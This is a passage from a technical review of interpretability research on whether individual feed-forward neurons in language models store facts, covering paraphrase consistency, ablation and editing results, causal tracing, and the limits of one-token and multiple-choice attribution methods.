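Dai's procedure cannot test whether a fact has the same neurons in every phrasing, because it discards the neurons that do not recur. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, selected neurons for each phrasing separately and then compared the lists. They used 27,610 facts from ParaRel, the same collection of templates, and three left-to-right models. Their consistency score for a fact is

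$$\text{CS} = \frac{\text{number of neurons selected for at least two phrasings}}{\text{number of neurons selected for at least one phrasing}}.$$

If five phrasings select 40 different neurons in total, and three of these neurons appear on more than one list, the score is 0.075. The researchers called a fact inconsistent if its score was below 0.1. They repeated the analysis with three attribution methods, one of them Dai's, and counted the facts that all three methods classed as inconsistent:

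| Model | Inconsistent facts, threshold of 0.1 | Inconsistent facts, threshold fitted to the data | Average score of the consistent facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42% | 53% | 0.21 |
| Llama-2-7B | 55% | 70% | 0.21 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77% | 70% | 0.16 |

The last column uses Dai's method with a threshold of 0.1, which the researchers chose themselves. The percentages depend on that choice. The average scores are harder to attribute to it. Even for the "consistent" facts, about four fifths of the selected neurons appeared for only one phrasing.

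Some of this inconsistency could come from the cutoff. If a neuron needs 0.2 times the highest score to make the list, one that reaches 0.21 on one phrasing and 0.19 on another appears on only one of the two lists. Chen and colleagues therefore also set the weights of the selected neurons to zero and measured how well this erased the answer to the original phrasing and to the others. They also checked whether the model still answered unrelated questions. The results for Llama-3-8B were as follows, with higher scores better in the middle three columns:

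| Erased neurons | Facts | Original phrasing | Other phrasings | Unrelated questions | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected for the original phrasing | Consistent | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Selected for the original phrasing | Inconsistent | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Selected for any phrasing | Consistent | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Selected for any phrasing | Inconsistent | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
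| Selected by average score | Inconsistent | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons for one phrasing hardly affected the other phrasings. Erasing the neurons for all phrasings did affect them, but it also seriously damaged the model. Part of that damage may be due to the number of neurons erased, since the lists for different phrasings barely overlap and add up to a large set. The experiment had no control that erased the same number of random neurons.

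The last row of the table supports a milder conclusion than Chen and colleagues' claim that neurons correspond to queries rather than facts. For that row, they scored each neuron by $0.7\mu - 0.3\sigma$, where $\mu$ is its average score over the phrasings and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. A neuron that reaches 0.15 times the highest score on every phrasing never passes a cutoff of 0.2, but it scores well on this measure. The effect of erasing the neurons selected this way carried over to other phrasings much better (0.30 instead of 0.04), and erasing them did little other damage. So even inconsistent facts seem to have some neurons that matter in several phrasings, and a separate cutoff for each phrasing misses many of them.

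Attention also affects which neurons become active. When the researchers reduced the largest attention scores for a query, activations fell sharply in the neurons selected for that query but changed little in those selected for other phrasings. A list of feed-forward neurons therefore leaves out part of what produces the answer.

### Changing the neurons changes the answer

When Niu and colleagues set the plural neuron in BERT to zero, the probability of every plural modifier they tested fell, including words such as "two" and "several" that they had not used to find the neuron. The probability of most singular modifiers rose. Yet suppressing the selected neurons rarely changed which determiner the model chose. The share of correct choices fell from 100 to 94.8 percent, and by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points on three related tasks.

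Editing knowledge neurons to install new facts has also had low success rates. Niu and colleagues quote a 2023 evaluation by Yunzhi Yao and colleagues (not the team that studied agreement in Pythia-1B), which tested such edits on two sets of facts. The edits succeeded in 22.5 and 47.9 percent of cases in T5-XL, and in 11.3 and 1.7 percent in GPT-J, a left-to-right model with 6 billion parameters.

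These results show that the selected neurons seldom determine the answer alone, but the neurons may still contain relevant information. If "those" is 1,000 times as probable as "that", a tenfold reduction in this ratio is a large effect, but it still leaves "those" 100 times as probable. A test that counts only changes in the top answer would record no effect.

Niu and colleagues separately question what the neurons represent. Suppressing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", a word that can modify a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but occurs more often with plural ones. The researchers found similar but weaker effects for other words, such as "all" and "unified". They conclude that the neuron reflects patterns of word co-occurrence, and that such patterns are not knowledge.

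The evidence for co-occurrence is reasonable, although it rests on a handful of words. The further conclusion that this is "not knowledge" is less convincing, because a language model learns everything from text, including that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. A better test is whether a change to the model carries over to other statements of the same fact. Niu and colleagues applied this test to ROME, an editing method that changes a feed-forward block's whole output matrix instead of a few neurons. The edited models gave the new answer in 96 to 100 percent of cases, but the change often did not extend to equivalent statements. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

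The Rome example is a demanding test because the edit left the true fact about Italy in place. The tooth pain example is stronger evidence. Both indicate that an edit can change a model's response to particular words without changing a general record of the fact. However, they test ROME's edits, not neurons selected using gradients.

### Sets of neurons that can replace each other

Suppressing neurons may also have little effect because other neurons can serve the same function, as in the earlier example of two neurons that back each other up. Chen and colleagues mention previous work that found such groups and called them degenerate knowledge neurons.

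Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, provide evidence of this kind from Llama-2, although they selected neurons by their activations, not gradients. They looked for neurons that respond to a relation, such as the one between a company and its chief executive, regardless of which company it is. For each of 12 relations, they mixed prompts that the model answered correctly with prompts about other relations. They averaged each neuron's activation over the tokens of a prompt and measured how well this average separated the two kinds of prompt. They then set the 3,000 neurons with the best separation to zero and tested the model on 50 facts about subjects that had not appeared in the search.

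They define neurons more broadly than usual, counting the two factors of each gated unit separately and adding the coordinates of the block's output. This gives 835,584 neurons in Llama-2-7B instead of 352,256. The 3,000 they removed are about 0.4 percent of the larger total.

To test for a joint effect, the researchers looked at the 103 prompts, across the 12 relations, that the model answered correctly without the top 1,000 neurons but incorrectly without the top 3,000. When they removed only the neurons ranked 1,001 to 3,000, the model failed on 25 of these prompts. It answered the other 78 correctly when either group was removed alone, but not when both were removed.

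This pattern could come from two groups of neurons that can replace each other, or from a gradual loss in which the answer changes only after enough neurons are ablated. In either case, ablating one small group doesn't reveal everything that supports the answer. In the published abstract, Liu and colleagues say that the neurons contribute jointly and that none of them fully encodes a fact on its own.

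### Editing a fact where it does not seem to be

If changing a component changes the answer, one might conclude that the fact was there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, show why this doesn't follow. Their experiments concern whole feed-forward layers, not single neurons, and they located facts with causal tracing instead of gradients. Causal tracing starts by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject, so that the model no longer gives the right answer. The experimenter then restores the original output of one layer, or a few neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the answer's probability returns:

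$$\text{Tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}.$$

In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the location of the Space Needle, and noise reduces this to 0.001. If restoring a layer brought the probability back to 0.47, the tracing effect would be about 0.51.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" traced 652 facts in GPT-J and used the editing method ROME to install a false answer for each fact at each of nine layers. If tracing showed where a fact was stored and editing worked best there, layers with a large tracing effect should have been the easiest to edit. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success,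 and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

The last comparison is less striking than it looks. Edits achieved more than 96 percent of the maximum possible change at every layer except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for the tracing effect to explain. But the researchers also tried four other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and three more editing methods. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained only 58.5 percent of the variance on average, leaving more for the tracing effect to explain, but the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

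Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some do. An edit can override what other layers contribute, so its success doesn't show that the old fact was stored at the edited location. The same reasoning applies to the neuron edits in BERT. Adding a large multiple of the new answer's embedding to a neuron's output vector promotes that answer whenever the neuron is active, whether or not the neuron stored the old one. Zeroing a neuron avoids this problem because it adds no new information, but it doesn't show what the neuron contributed.

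Niu and colleagues accept that tracing and editing results diverge, but they disagree with Hase and colleagues' suggestion that a better understanding of a model's mechanism may not help to control it. They think the understanding so far has been too limited because it has focused on the feed-forward blocks.

### Neurons that could pass every test without storing the fact

A neuron could become active whenever the text mentions Ireland, and later layers could rely on it to identify the country. It would score high for "Dublin", recur in every phrasing and make the answer less likely when set to zero. It would therefore satisfy all three premises without storing anything about Dublin. Ruling this out would require testing whether removing the neuron also impairs the model's recall of other facts about Ireland, such as its language or currency.

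A neuron for the relation, like the one that Arora and colleagues steered on questions about state capitals, could pass the same tests. Liu and colleagues found more general evidence that such neurons exist. For most of the 12 relations, zeroing 3,000 neurons for the relation lowered accuracy on new subjects, while zeroing 3,000 random neurons had little effect. The new subjects did not appear in the facts used to find the neurons, so memorised facts about individual subjects cannot explain the drop.

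All the prompts for a relation came from the same kind of template, so some of the selected neurons may respond to words such as "CEO" rather than to the relation itself. The researchers found the neurons using only English prompts, but removing them usually lowered accuracy in the five other languages tested too, which partly addresses this concern.

The neurons were not exclusive to one relation either. The sets for a person's father and mother shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, probably in part because many of the same people appeared in both sets of prompts. In Llama-2-7B, removing the neurons for some relations improved accuracy on others. For example, accuracy on questions about a person's mother rose when the researchers removed the neurons for any of five other relations. Because removing neurons can raise or lower accuracy, a fall in one answer's probability is weak evidence about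 what those neurons do in general.

### Routing in GPT-2

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, argues that supposed knowledge neurons direct the model's processing instead of storing facts. He examined the last feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small, which has 3,072 neurons, and assigned roles to 27 of them, such as suppressing wrong candidates or shifting the output towards common words like "the" and "and". He calls these routing neurons and argues that they adjust a prediction that attention has already largely assembled.

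Balogh applied integrated gradients to 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each. On average, 7.3 of the 20 were among the 27 routing neurons, while random selection would give about 0.18. Eight of the routing neurons ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 prompts. Neurons that recur for facts as different as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold are unlikely to store either one.

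Setting the selected neurons to zero raised the correct answer's probability by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose for 17 of the 20 prompts and fell noticeably for only one. This is surprising because neurons with high positive scores should support the answer. One possible explanation is that the neurons were ranked by absolute value, which would also select neurons that suppress the answer. Another is that integrated gradients describe the effect of changing the whole layer, while the test removed only 20 neurons.

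The study is a useful warning about common neurons, but it is weak evidence against storage in general. It has a single author and covers one layer of a small, old model. Balogh also took the top 20 neurons for each prompt without applying the paraphrase filter that Dai and colleagues used. In BERT, facts with different relations shared almost none of the neurons that passed that filter, so the overlap Balogh found may depend on the model, the layer or the selection procedure. Balogh leaves open whether his conclusion applies to BERT.

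The last layer is also an unlikely place to find the origin of a fact. Balogh ranked the vocabulary by what the block's remaining 3,000 or so neurons wrote to the residual stream. For 15 prompts about capitals, the right answer never reached the top ten, which supports the claim that the block does not look up capitals. But if the answer reaches this block through attention, an earlier feed-forward block may have supplied it. Kevin Meng and colleagues, who developed ROME, proposed that middle feed-forward layers retrieve a fact and later attention layers copy it to the output. Niu and colleagues found that this pattern does not appear for every fact.

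### Replies to the objections

Dai and colleagues presented their edits as a proof of concept and expected that fuller control would require more neurons. That is a fair response to the low success rates, and the Llama-2 experiments support it, since accuracy on a relation generally fell further as Liu and colleagues removed more of its neurons. The number required varied greatly between relations. Removing 50 neurons reduced accuracy on questions about which constellation a star belongs to from 80 to 50 percent, while accuracy on people's occupations was still about 20 percent after 50,000 were removed.

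But this reply weakens much of the original claim. Thousands of neurons are not a specific location for one fact, and removing more of them also damages other relations. Liu and colleagues found that this damage became noticeable once they had removed somewhere between 3,000 and 10,000 neurons. Their experiments don't contradict the view that the model stores facts in a distributed form, with each neuron contributing to many facts. But in that case, a short list of high-scoring neurons would describe only a small part of the storage.

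The evidence may also be stronger for some facts than for others. Liu and colleagues compared answers that persisted after 3,000 neurons were removed with answers that did not, and counted how often each fact's subject and object appeared together in a large public text collection. For most relations, the facts whose answers persisted had higher counts. The difference was statistically significant in the 13-billion-parameter model (p = 0.03) but not in the smaller one (p = 0.11), and the collection is only a stand-in for Llama-2's unpublished training data. If the pattern is real, a model may have more ways to retrieve facts that appear often in its training data, and ablation would then underestimate the neurons involved in those facts.

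Another reply is to drop the claim about storage and keep the scores. A neuron can be causally important without storing anything, and an attribution score is meant to measure only the neuron's contribution to one output. If someone wants to know which neurons helped to produce "Dublin" on a particular prompt, a neuron that recognises Ireland or promotes capitals is a correct result. Someone who wants to delete a fact, for example because it is private information about a person, needs the stronger claim that the neurons store it. After the deletion, the model must also fail on phrasings that were not used to select the neurons, and on questions that ask about the fact from the other direction.

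## Why the methods have been tested on one-token answers

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from one-token answers. Chen, Dejl and Toni describe earlier gradient-based work as focused mainly on "single-token triplet facts". A triplet fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, and the model is given the first two and has to supply the object. "Single-token" means that the answer has to be one token in the model's vocabulary. These two restrictions are independent. The answer to "132 − 129 =" is one token but not part of a triplet fact, while "New Delhi" completes a triplet fact but usually takes at least two tokens.

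### More kinds of content, but still short answers

Researchers have largely dropped the restriction on content. Juneja and Agarwal tried the method on subject-verb agreement in 2022, and Arora, Wu and colleagues later used RelP on sums and on questions that take two steps. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, went furthest, with 46 tasks that range from verb agreement to predicting whether an object will float. The restriction on length has changed much less:

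| Study | Model | Task | Target function | Answer | Position scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, 2022 (conference version) | BERT-base | Triplet facts | Probability of the correct word | One token | The mask |
| Niu and colleagues, 2024 | BERT | "This", "that", "these" or "those" | Probability of the correct word | One token | The mask |
| Chen, Dejl and Toni, 2025 | Llama-2-7B | Multiple-choice questions | Probability of the correct letter | One letter | Not specified |
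| Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | Verb agreement | Difference between two verbs' logits | One token | All |
| Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Two-step questions about capitals | Sum of the five highest logits | One token | All |
| Han and colleagues, August 2026 | Six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters | 46 language and reasoning tasks | Difference between two answers' logits | One token or a few | Last token of the prompt |
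| Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | Names, arithmetic, science questions, agreement | Difference between two tokens' logits | One token | All |
| Yao and colleagues, October 2026 | Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B | Verb agreement | Log ratio of two verbs' probabilities | One token | The subject and later positions |

The largest model in the table has about a thousand times as many parameters as BERT-base, and the tasks now include code and social reasoning. But even the multiple-choice study, which was meant to examine long answers, had the model output a single letter.

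### What makes one token convenient

Computing a gradient requires a single number to differentiate. For a one-token answer, the token's probability or logit is an obvious choice, but there is no equally obvious number for an explanation of why ice floats. A good explanation might begin with "Because", "Ice" or "The", and a neuron that makes one good wording more likely can make another less likely. Researchers can use a target function for a whole sequence, but they have to decide which wording to use and how to combine its tokens' probabilities or logits.

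BERT's design also encouraged the restriction to one-token answers, because a cloze query with one mask has room for only one token. Testing BERT on the capital of India, New Delhi, would require two masks, which reveals the length of the answer. BERT would then fill each mask independently of its choice for the other. *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) mentions several methods from 2020 for filling in names of more than one token. With these methods, however, the result depends on the procedure for choosing tokens as well as on what the model has learned. *Knowledge-Aware Language Model Pretraining* (2020) gives this dependence as the reason that LAMA, the test set from Petroni and colleagues, leaves out longer answers.

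A one-token answer also comes from a single prediction, so the scores have a natural position, which is the mask in BERT and the last token of the prompt in a left-to-right model. A long answer has many such positions, and the same neuron may help at some and hinder at others. Even with a one-token answer, scoring only the last position can miss a lot, such as the neurons that act at the subject in the agreement circuit from Yao and colleagues.

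One-token answers are also easier to check. After an intervention, a program can compare the probability of the correct token with its earlier value, or with the probability of one wrong token. In the agreement test, Yao and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the model preferred "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". If an intervention changes an explanation, however, someone has to decide whether the new version is still right.

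This can be difficult even for a single word. *Common Sense Beyond English* gives the example "birds have [mask]", where "legs" and "eyes" are both correct. A test that accepts only one of them would count a shift to the other as a loss of knowledge. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) avoids this by using only relations with one correct object for each subject. It also restricts the model's answers to a list of candidates for the relation.

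Finally, paraphrased prompts for facts already exist. Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, built ParaRel, a set of 328 templates, from the 41 relations in LAMA, leaving out three that were poorly defined or mixed different kinds of entity. They searched Wikipedia for more ways to express each relation and asked annotators whether the resulting sentences were paraphrases.

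A template works for every subject of its relation, so these few hundred templates were enough to generate every prompt in the BERT study. Questions that ask for explanations have no comparable templates. A researcher can reword the question of why ice floats, but can't reuse the new wording to ask why bread rises. The new wording may also lead the model to a different explanation, and the paraphrase filter would then be comparing the neurons behind different answers.

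### How the datasets handle longer names

LAMA leaves out longer names rather than scoring part of them. According to *How to Query Language Models?* (2021), the test set contains only triplets whose object is a single token in BERT's vocabulary. *Knowledge-Aware Language Model Pretraining* describes the filter slightly differently, saying it depends on the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) of the model under test. ParaRel took its relations from LAMA, and Dai and colleagues used one mask per query, so their method could not test objects longer than one token.

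The newer datasets have similar restrictions. Yao and colleagues used only nouns and verbs that are single tokens in both the singular and the plural. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Arora, Acharya and colleagues used, each prompt has one label for the next token, so only the first token of a longer answer would count.

Filtering is a sound way to get a clean test, but it skews the facts studied toward well-known places and people, because tokenizers mostly reserve single tokens for frequent strings. A model may have more ways to retrieve those facts than rare ones, as the evidence from Llama-2 suggested, and the results may not hold for less common names.

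Which answers pass the filter also depends on the language and the model. *Common Sense Beyond English* points out that in many languages, many concepts take more than one token, such as "library" in Chinese. A list of names that are single tokens for BERT has to be checked again before it is used with Llama, because some of the names may be split into several tokens in Llama's vocabulary. A method that reads only one prediction would score just the first token of those names.

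### When two answers share a first token

Scoring only the first token would allow longer names, but it fails when two answers begin the same way. "New York" and "New Delhi" both begin with "New". The probability of this token is the total probability of everything that can follow it:

$$p(\text{New}) = p(\text{New Delhi}) + p(\text{New York}) + p(\text{New Zealand}) + \dots$$

Suppose a model completes "The capital of India is" with "New Delhi" at a probability of 0.80 and "New York" at 0.05, and ablating a certain neuron at the word "India" swaps the two probabilities. The neuron matters for the fact, but a test on the first token would show no effect, because the probability of "New" is 0.85 both before and after. But a neuron that makes every name beginning with "New" more likely can score high for both cities. It may also recur across paraphrases, so the paraphrase filter would not remove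 it.

The problem is worse if the target function is the difference between two answers' logits. Measured on the first token, that difference is

$$F = z_{\text{New}} - z_{\text{New}} = 0$$

whatever the activations are. The gradient is therefore zero for every neuron, and so is every attribution score.

Scoring the second token solves the problem for this pair. The probability of the whole name is

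$$p(\text{New Delhi}) = p(\text{New}) \times p(\text{Delhi} \mid \text{New}),$$

and only the second factor separates it from "New York". The researcher can add "New" to the prompt and use the probability of "Delhi" as the target function. This is a new prediction at a new position, and the neurons there have different activations.

But for other names, the second token carries little information about the fact. After "Los", the token "Angeles" is likely in almost any context, and the neurons that promote it may only be completing a familiar phrase. So any fixed rule, such as always scoring the first or the last token, will miss the informative part of some names.

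### Forty-six tasks scored at the last position

The study by Han and colleagues shows that tests with short answers can cover a wide range of tasks. They asked whether different kinds of tasks depend on different neurons, much as different tasks engage different regions of the human brain. Their 46 tasks fall into four domains, with 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. For each task, they wrote pairs of prompts that differ in a detail that changes the answer. In one physical task, a flashlight points at rough charcoal in one prompt and at a shiny steel blade in the other, and the model has to answer "absorbs" or "reflects".

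They used only pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly. They calculated each neuron's attribution patching score at the last token of the prompt, using the difference between the two answers' logits as the target function. They then added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task.

For each task, they then selected the highest-scoring 0.1 percent of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. Every prompt has a last token directly before the answer, so by reading the scores there, they can combine prompts of different lengths and structures.

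To compare two tasks, the researchers divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 12.9 percent for tasks from the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks from different domains. For two lists of equal length, this means that about 23 percent of each list's neurons are shared in the first case and 6 percent in the second. Random lists would share about 0.1 percent, so even tasks from different domains have far more neurons in common than chance would produce. When the researchers grouped the tasks by overlap alone, the groups largely matched the four domains.

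Tasks in the same domain also tend to use similar words, which could explain some of this overlap. To check this, the researchers grouped the tasks by how similar their prompts were. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the four domains, grouping by neurons scored 0.78, while grouping by the best measure of text similarity scored 0.39. In GPT-2, which could do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks, the neurons did not separate the three reasoning domains. Shared vocabulary may therefore explain part of the grouping in the larger models, but probably not all of it.

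### How much the selected neurons matter

Han and colleagues also tested the neurons by intervention. They took the neurons selected for one task and, while the model worked on another task, replaced their activations with those from the version with the opposite answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain, compared with 2.5 points when they came from different domains. For social reasoning, the drops were 7.9 and 2.0 points, a smaller difference that was not statistically significant.

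These figures overstate how much the models depend on the selected neurons, because the intervention introduces information that points to the wrong answer. The researchers also tried setting the neurons to zero or to their average activations in one of the six models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct:

| Domain of both tasks | Opposite prompt's activations | Average activations | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
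| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The numbers are percentage-point drops in accuracy. The effect was still larger within domains than between them, which supports the claim of specialisation. But the model answered most questions correctly even without the neurons' usual contribution.

### What the last position leaves out

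Scores at the last position do not cover neurons that process "charcoal" where the word appears. This affects how to interpret the study's finding that language neurons appear from the early layers onwards, while neurons for the other domains are mostly in the middle and late layers. Han and colleagues suggest that the model first parses the language and then reasons about it.

The choice of position could produce part of this pattern. In three of the eight language tasks, the examples differ in the word just before the answer, as in "Some customers know these" and "Some customers know this", so the activations at the last position differ starting in the first layer. In the flashlight task, both prompts end with "Answer:", and the difference between charcoal and steel has to reach that position through attention. Early neurons that respond to charcoal would get no score even if the answer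 depended on them. Scoring every position would show whether the domains really differ in this way.

In six of the study's nine social tasks, the two answers listed also begin with the same word, as in "Ali feels joyful" and "Ali feels sad", or "Ali is Wei's boss" and "Ali is Wei's subordinate". The difference between the first tokens' logits would be zero in all six tasks, so the researchers must have used something else.

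The paper does not specify how they handled the social tasks. They may have added the shared words, "Ali feels", to the prompt, as they seem to have done in a task with invented words, where the listed answers are only the endings "ition" and "itions". In that case, the test is again about one word, "joyful" or "sad". Or they may have included later tokens in the target function.

Han and colleagues give one example of free-form text. They asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. Setting the language neurons to zero led to grammatical errors but left the physics correct, while zeroing the physical reasoning neurons did the reverse. To make the effects visible, they zeroed the top 5 percent of neurons, about 88,000, instead of 0.1 percent.

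In the accuracy tests, the domains were least distinct at this threshold. Replacing the activations of 5 percent of the neurons lowered accuracy by 43.0 points within a domain and by 16.6 points in other domains. The example shows how one could test neurons found using short tasks on longer answers, but one question is very little evidence that they work there.

### Effects on later tokens

A one-token test also misses effects on the rest of the answer. In a left-to-right model, attention lets later positions use what the model computed at earlier ones. A neuron active at the last word of a prompt might have no effect on the next token but make a particular word more likely five tokens later. If the target function includes only the next token, that neuron's gradient is zero.

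*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains how a model can learn such things even though it is trained only to predict the next token. During training, an error on a later token sends a gradient back through attention to earlier positions. The model can therefore learn to compute something at one position because it will help at a later one. The paper calls this pre-caching, a term from earlier work.

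In one of their experiments, the first half of each artificial sequence was random, and the second half consisted of the tokens that had most often followed "A" in the first half. To predict the second half, a model has to keep track of which tokens follow "A" in the first half, even though this doesn't help it predict the next random token. Two-layer models failed to learn the task when the researchers blocked the gradients between positions. In a trained model, a one-token test in the first half would give no reason to look for the neurons that keep track of which tokens follow "A".

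The researchers also trained small models on children's stories. Blocking these gradients raised the average loss from 2.53 to 3.29, and perplexity from about 13 to 27. But the models represented parts of speech and grammatical relations almost as well as before. So for simple grammar, looking only at the next token may miss little. If so, good results on verb agreement are weak evidence that the same methods would work on a longer answer.

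Rofin and colleagues then looked for features with effects on later tokens in Gemma 2 2B. These were features from a sparse autoencoder, not individual neurons. They removed a feature at position $i$ and measured the change $d_j$ in the model's predicted probabilities for each later token $j$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For each feature they computed

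$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j > i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}},$$

the total change for later tokens divided by the change for the next one. Features for code and other formal text were more likely than others to have very high or very low values.

$Q$ can be high even when a feature affects the next token more than any single later token, because the numerator adds up the effects at many positions. If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.02 and each of the following 30 by 0.01, $Q$ is 15, although the effect on each later token is half as large. A score based on the next token would still leave out most of this feature's total effect.

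Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from the residual stream at a single position. The maps relied less on features with a high $Q$ than on features that mainly affect the next token, which does not suggest that high-$Q$ features hold content the model has planned for later in the answer. The researchers take this as strong evidence that later tokens can be predicted from a model's internal state because nearby tokens require similar features, not because the model plans ahead.

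The result covers one fairly small model, linear predictions and a distance of a few tokens, so it does not rule out planning over a whole sentence or in larger models. Even this limited finding is a problem for attribution, because some features have much of their effect after the next token, and finding the neurons behind those effects requires a target function that includes the later tokens.

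## Multiple-choice questions as a substitute for long answers

A multiple-choice question lets a single token stand for a long answer. The researcher lists the answer among four options, labels them A to D, and instructs the model to reply with one letter. The probability of the correct letter is a single number with a gradient, however long the option is. Chen and colleagues used this idea to build a method called Query-Relevant Neuron Cluster Attribution (QRNCA), which they present in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*. They claim in the abstract that it allows researchers to examine "long-form answers beyond triplet facts".

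### From an answer to a letter

QRNCA finds the neurons for one query in five steps:

1. Turn the query into a question with four options. If it has no wrong options yet, draw them at random from the answers to other questions in the same domain.
2. Put the question into three prompt templates that tell the model to reply with the letter alone, and shuffle the order of the options.
3. Score each neuron by its contribution to the probability of the correct letter, and add up its scores over the three prompts.
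4. Mark down neurons that also score high for many other queries.
5. Take the 20 neurons with the highest remaining scores, and remove any that are common to more than 30 percent of the queries.

Shuffling the options lowers the total score of neurons that only promote one letter. Suppose the correct option is C in the first prompt, A in the second and B in the third. A neuron that promotes "C" might score 0.06 on the first prompt and −0.02 on each of the others, for a total of 0.02. A neuron that responds to the content of the correct option might score 0.03 on each prompt, for a total of 0.09. If the correct option had always been C, the first neuron would have totaled 0.18 and ranked above the second.

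However, some neurons make all four letters more likely, for example because they respond to the instruction to reply with a letter. These neurons get a positive score whatever the order of the options, so shuffling does not remove them, but the last two steps are meant to.

### Scores, discounts and common neurons

QRNCA uses integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. In the gated blocks of Llama and Mistral, Chen and colleagues vary the second factor, $u_i = x \cdot w_{\text{up},i}$. They also tried the gate, but it gave worse results. With $P_j$ for the probability of the correct letter on prompt $j$, and 16 steps, the score is

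$$\text{na}_i = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \frac{u_i^{(j)}}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} \frac{\partial P_j}{\partial u_i}\Big(\frac{k}{16}\,u^{(j)}\Big).$$

$Z$ is the sum of all the neurons' scores before normalization. Dividing by it makes scores comparable between queries but does not change the ranking within a query.

All neurons that score above 0.2 times the highest score for a query form that query's cluster. If there are $|C|$ clusters, one per query, and neuron $i$ appears in $n_i$ of them, its discount factor and final score are

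$$\text{ica}_i = \log\frac{|C|}{n_i + 1}, \qquad \text{naica}_i = \text{na}_i \times \text{ica}_i.$$

With 100 clusters, a neuron that appears in one cluster gets a factor of $\log(100/2) = 3.91$, and a neuron that appears in 30 gets $\log(100/31) = 1.17$. If their attribution scores are 0.010 and 0.030, their final scores are 0.039 and 0.035, so the rarer neuron ranks higher even though its attribution score is a third as large. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, a 2025 paper that describes QRNCA, compares this step to TF-IDF, a formula search engines use to give less weight to words found in many documents.

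The discount alone does not remove enough common neurons, so QRNCA also drops any neuron that appears in more than 30 percent of the clusters. In the example, it drops a neuron that appears in 31 clusters, whatever its score. This step left about 13 neurons per query for school subjects and 15 for languages. If every cluster started with at least 20 neurons, then five to seven of the top 20 were common neurons even after the discount.

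To see what common neurons do, the researchers multiplied each neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix and listed the tokens it promotes most. Some neurons promoted words such as "and" or "to", and others promoted punctuation or the names of months. One promoted "B" and another "C". Most common neurons were in the top layers. The filter missed some of them, and the researchers acknowledge that some neurons left in the top layers still represent option letters.

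Because of the discount, the result for a query depends on the other queries in the collection. A neuron that responds to biology in general would be common in a collection of only biology questions, but if one question in six were about biology, the same neuron could appear in every biology cluster and still stay under the 30 percent limit.

### Tests on Llama-2-7B

The tests used the instruction-tuned version of Llama-2-7B and two sets of questions. The first has 552 questions on six high-school subjects from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. The second has 600 questions, 100 each in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Japanese and Russian.

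For each question, the researchers doubled the selected neurons or set them to zero and recorded the percentage change in the probability of the correct letter. They then did the same to the same neurons on randomly chosen questions from unrelated fields. The probability change ratio compares the two averages:

$$\text{PCR} = \frac{|\text{average change on the neurons' own questions}|}{|\text{average change on unrelated questions}|}.$$

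A ratio of 1 means that the neurons affect unrelated questions just as much. The adapted knowledge-neuron method in the table applies the earlier BERT method to the multiple-choice prompts:

| Method | Subjects, doubling | Subjects, zeroing | Languages, doubling | Languages, zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 1.0 | 0.55 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Highest activation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Adapted knowledge neurons | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
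| QRNCA without the discount | 2.5 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
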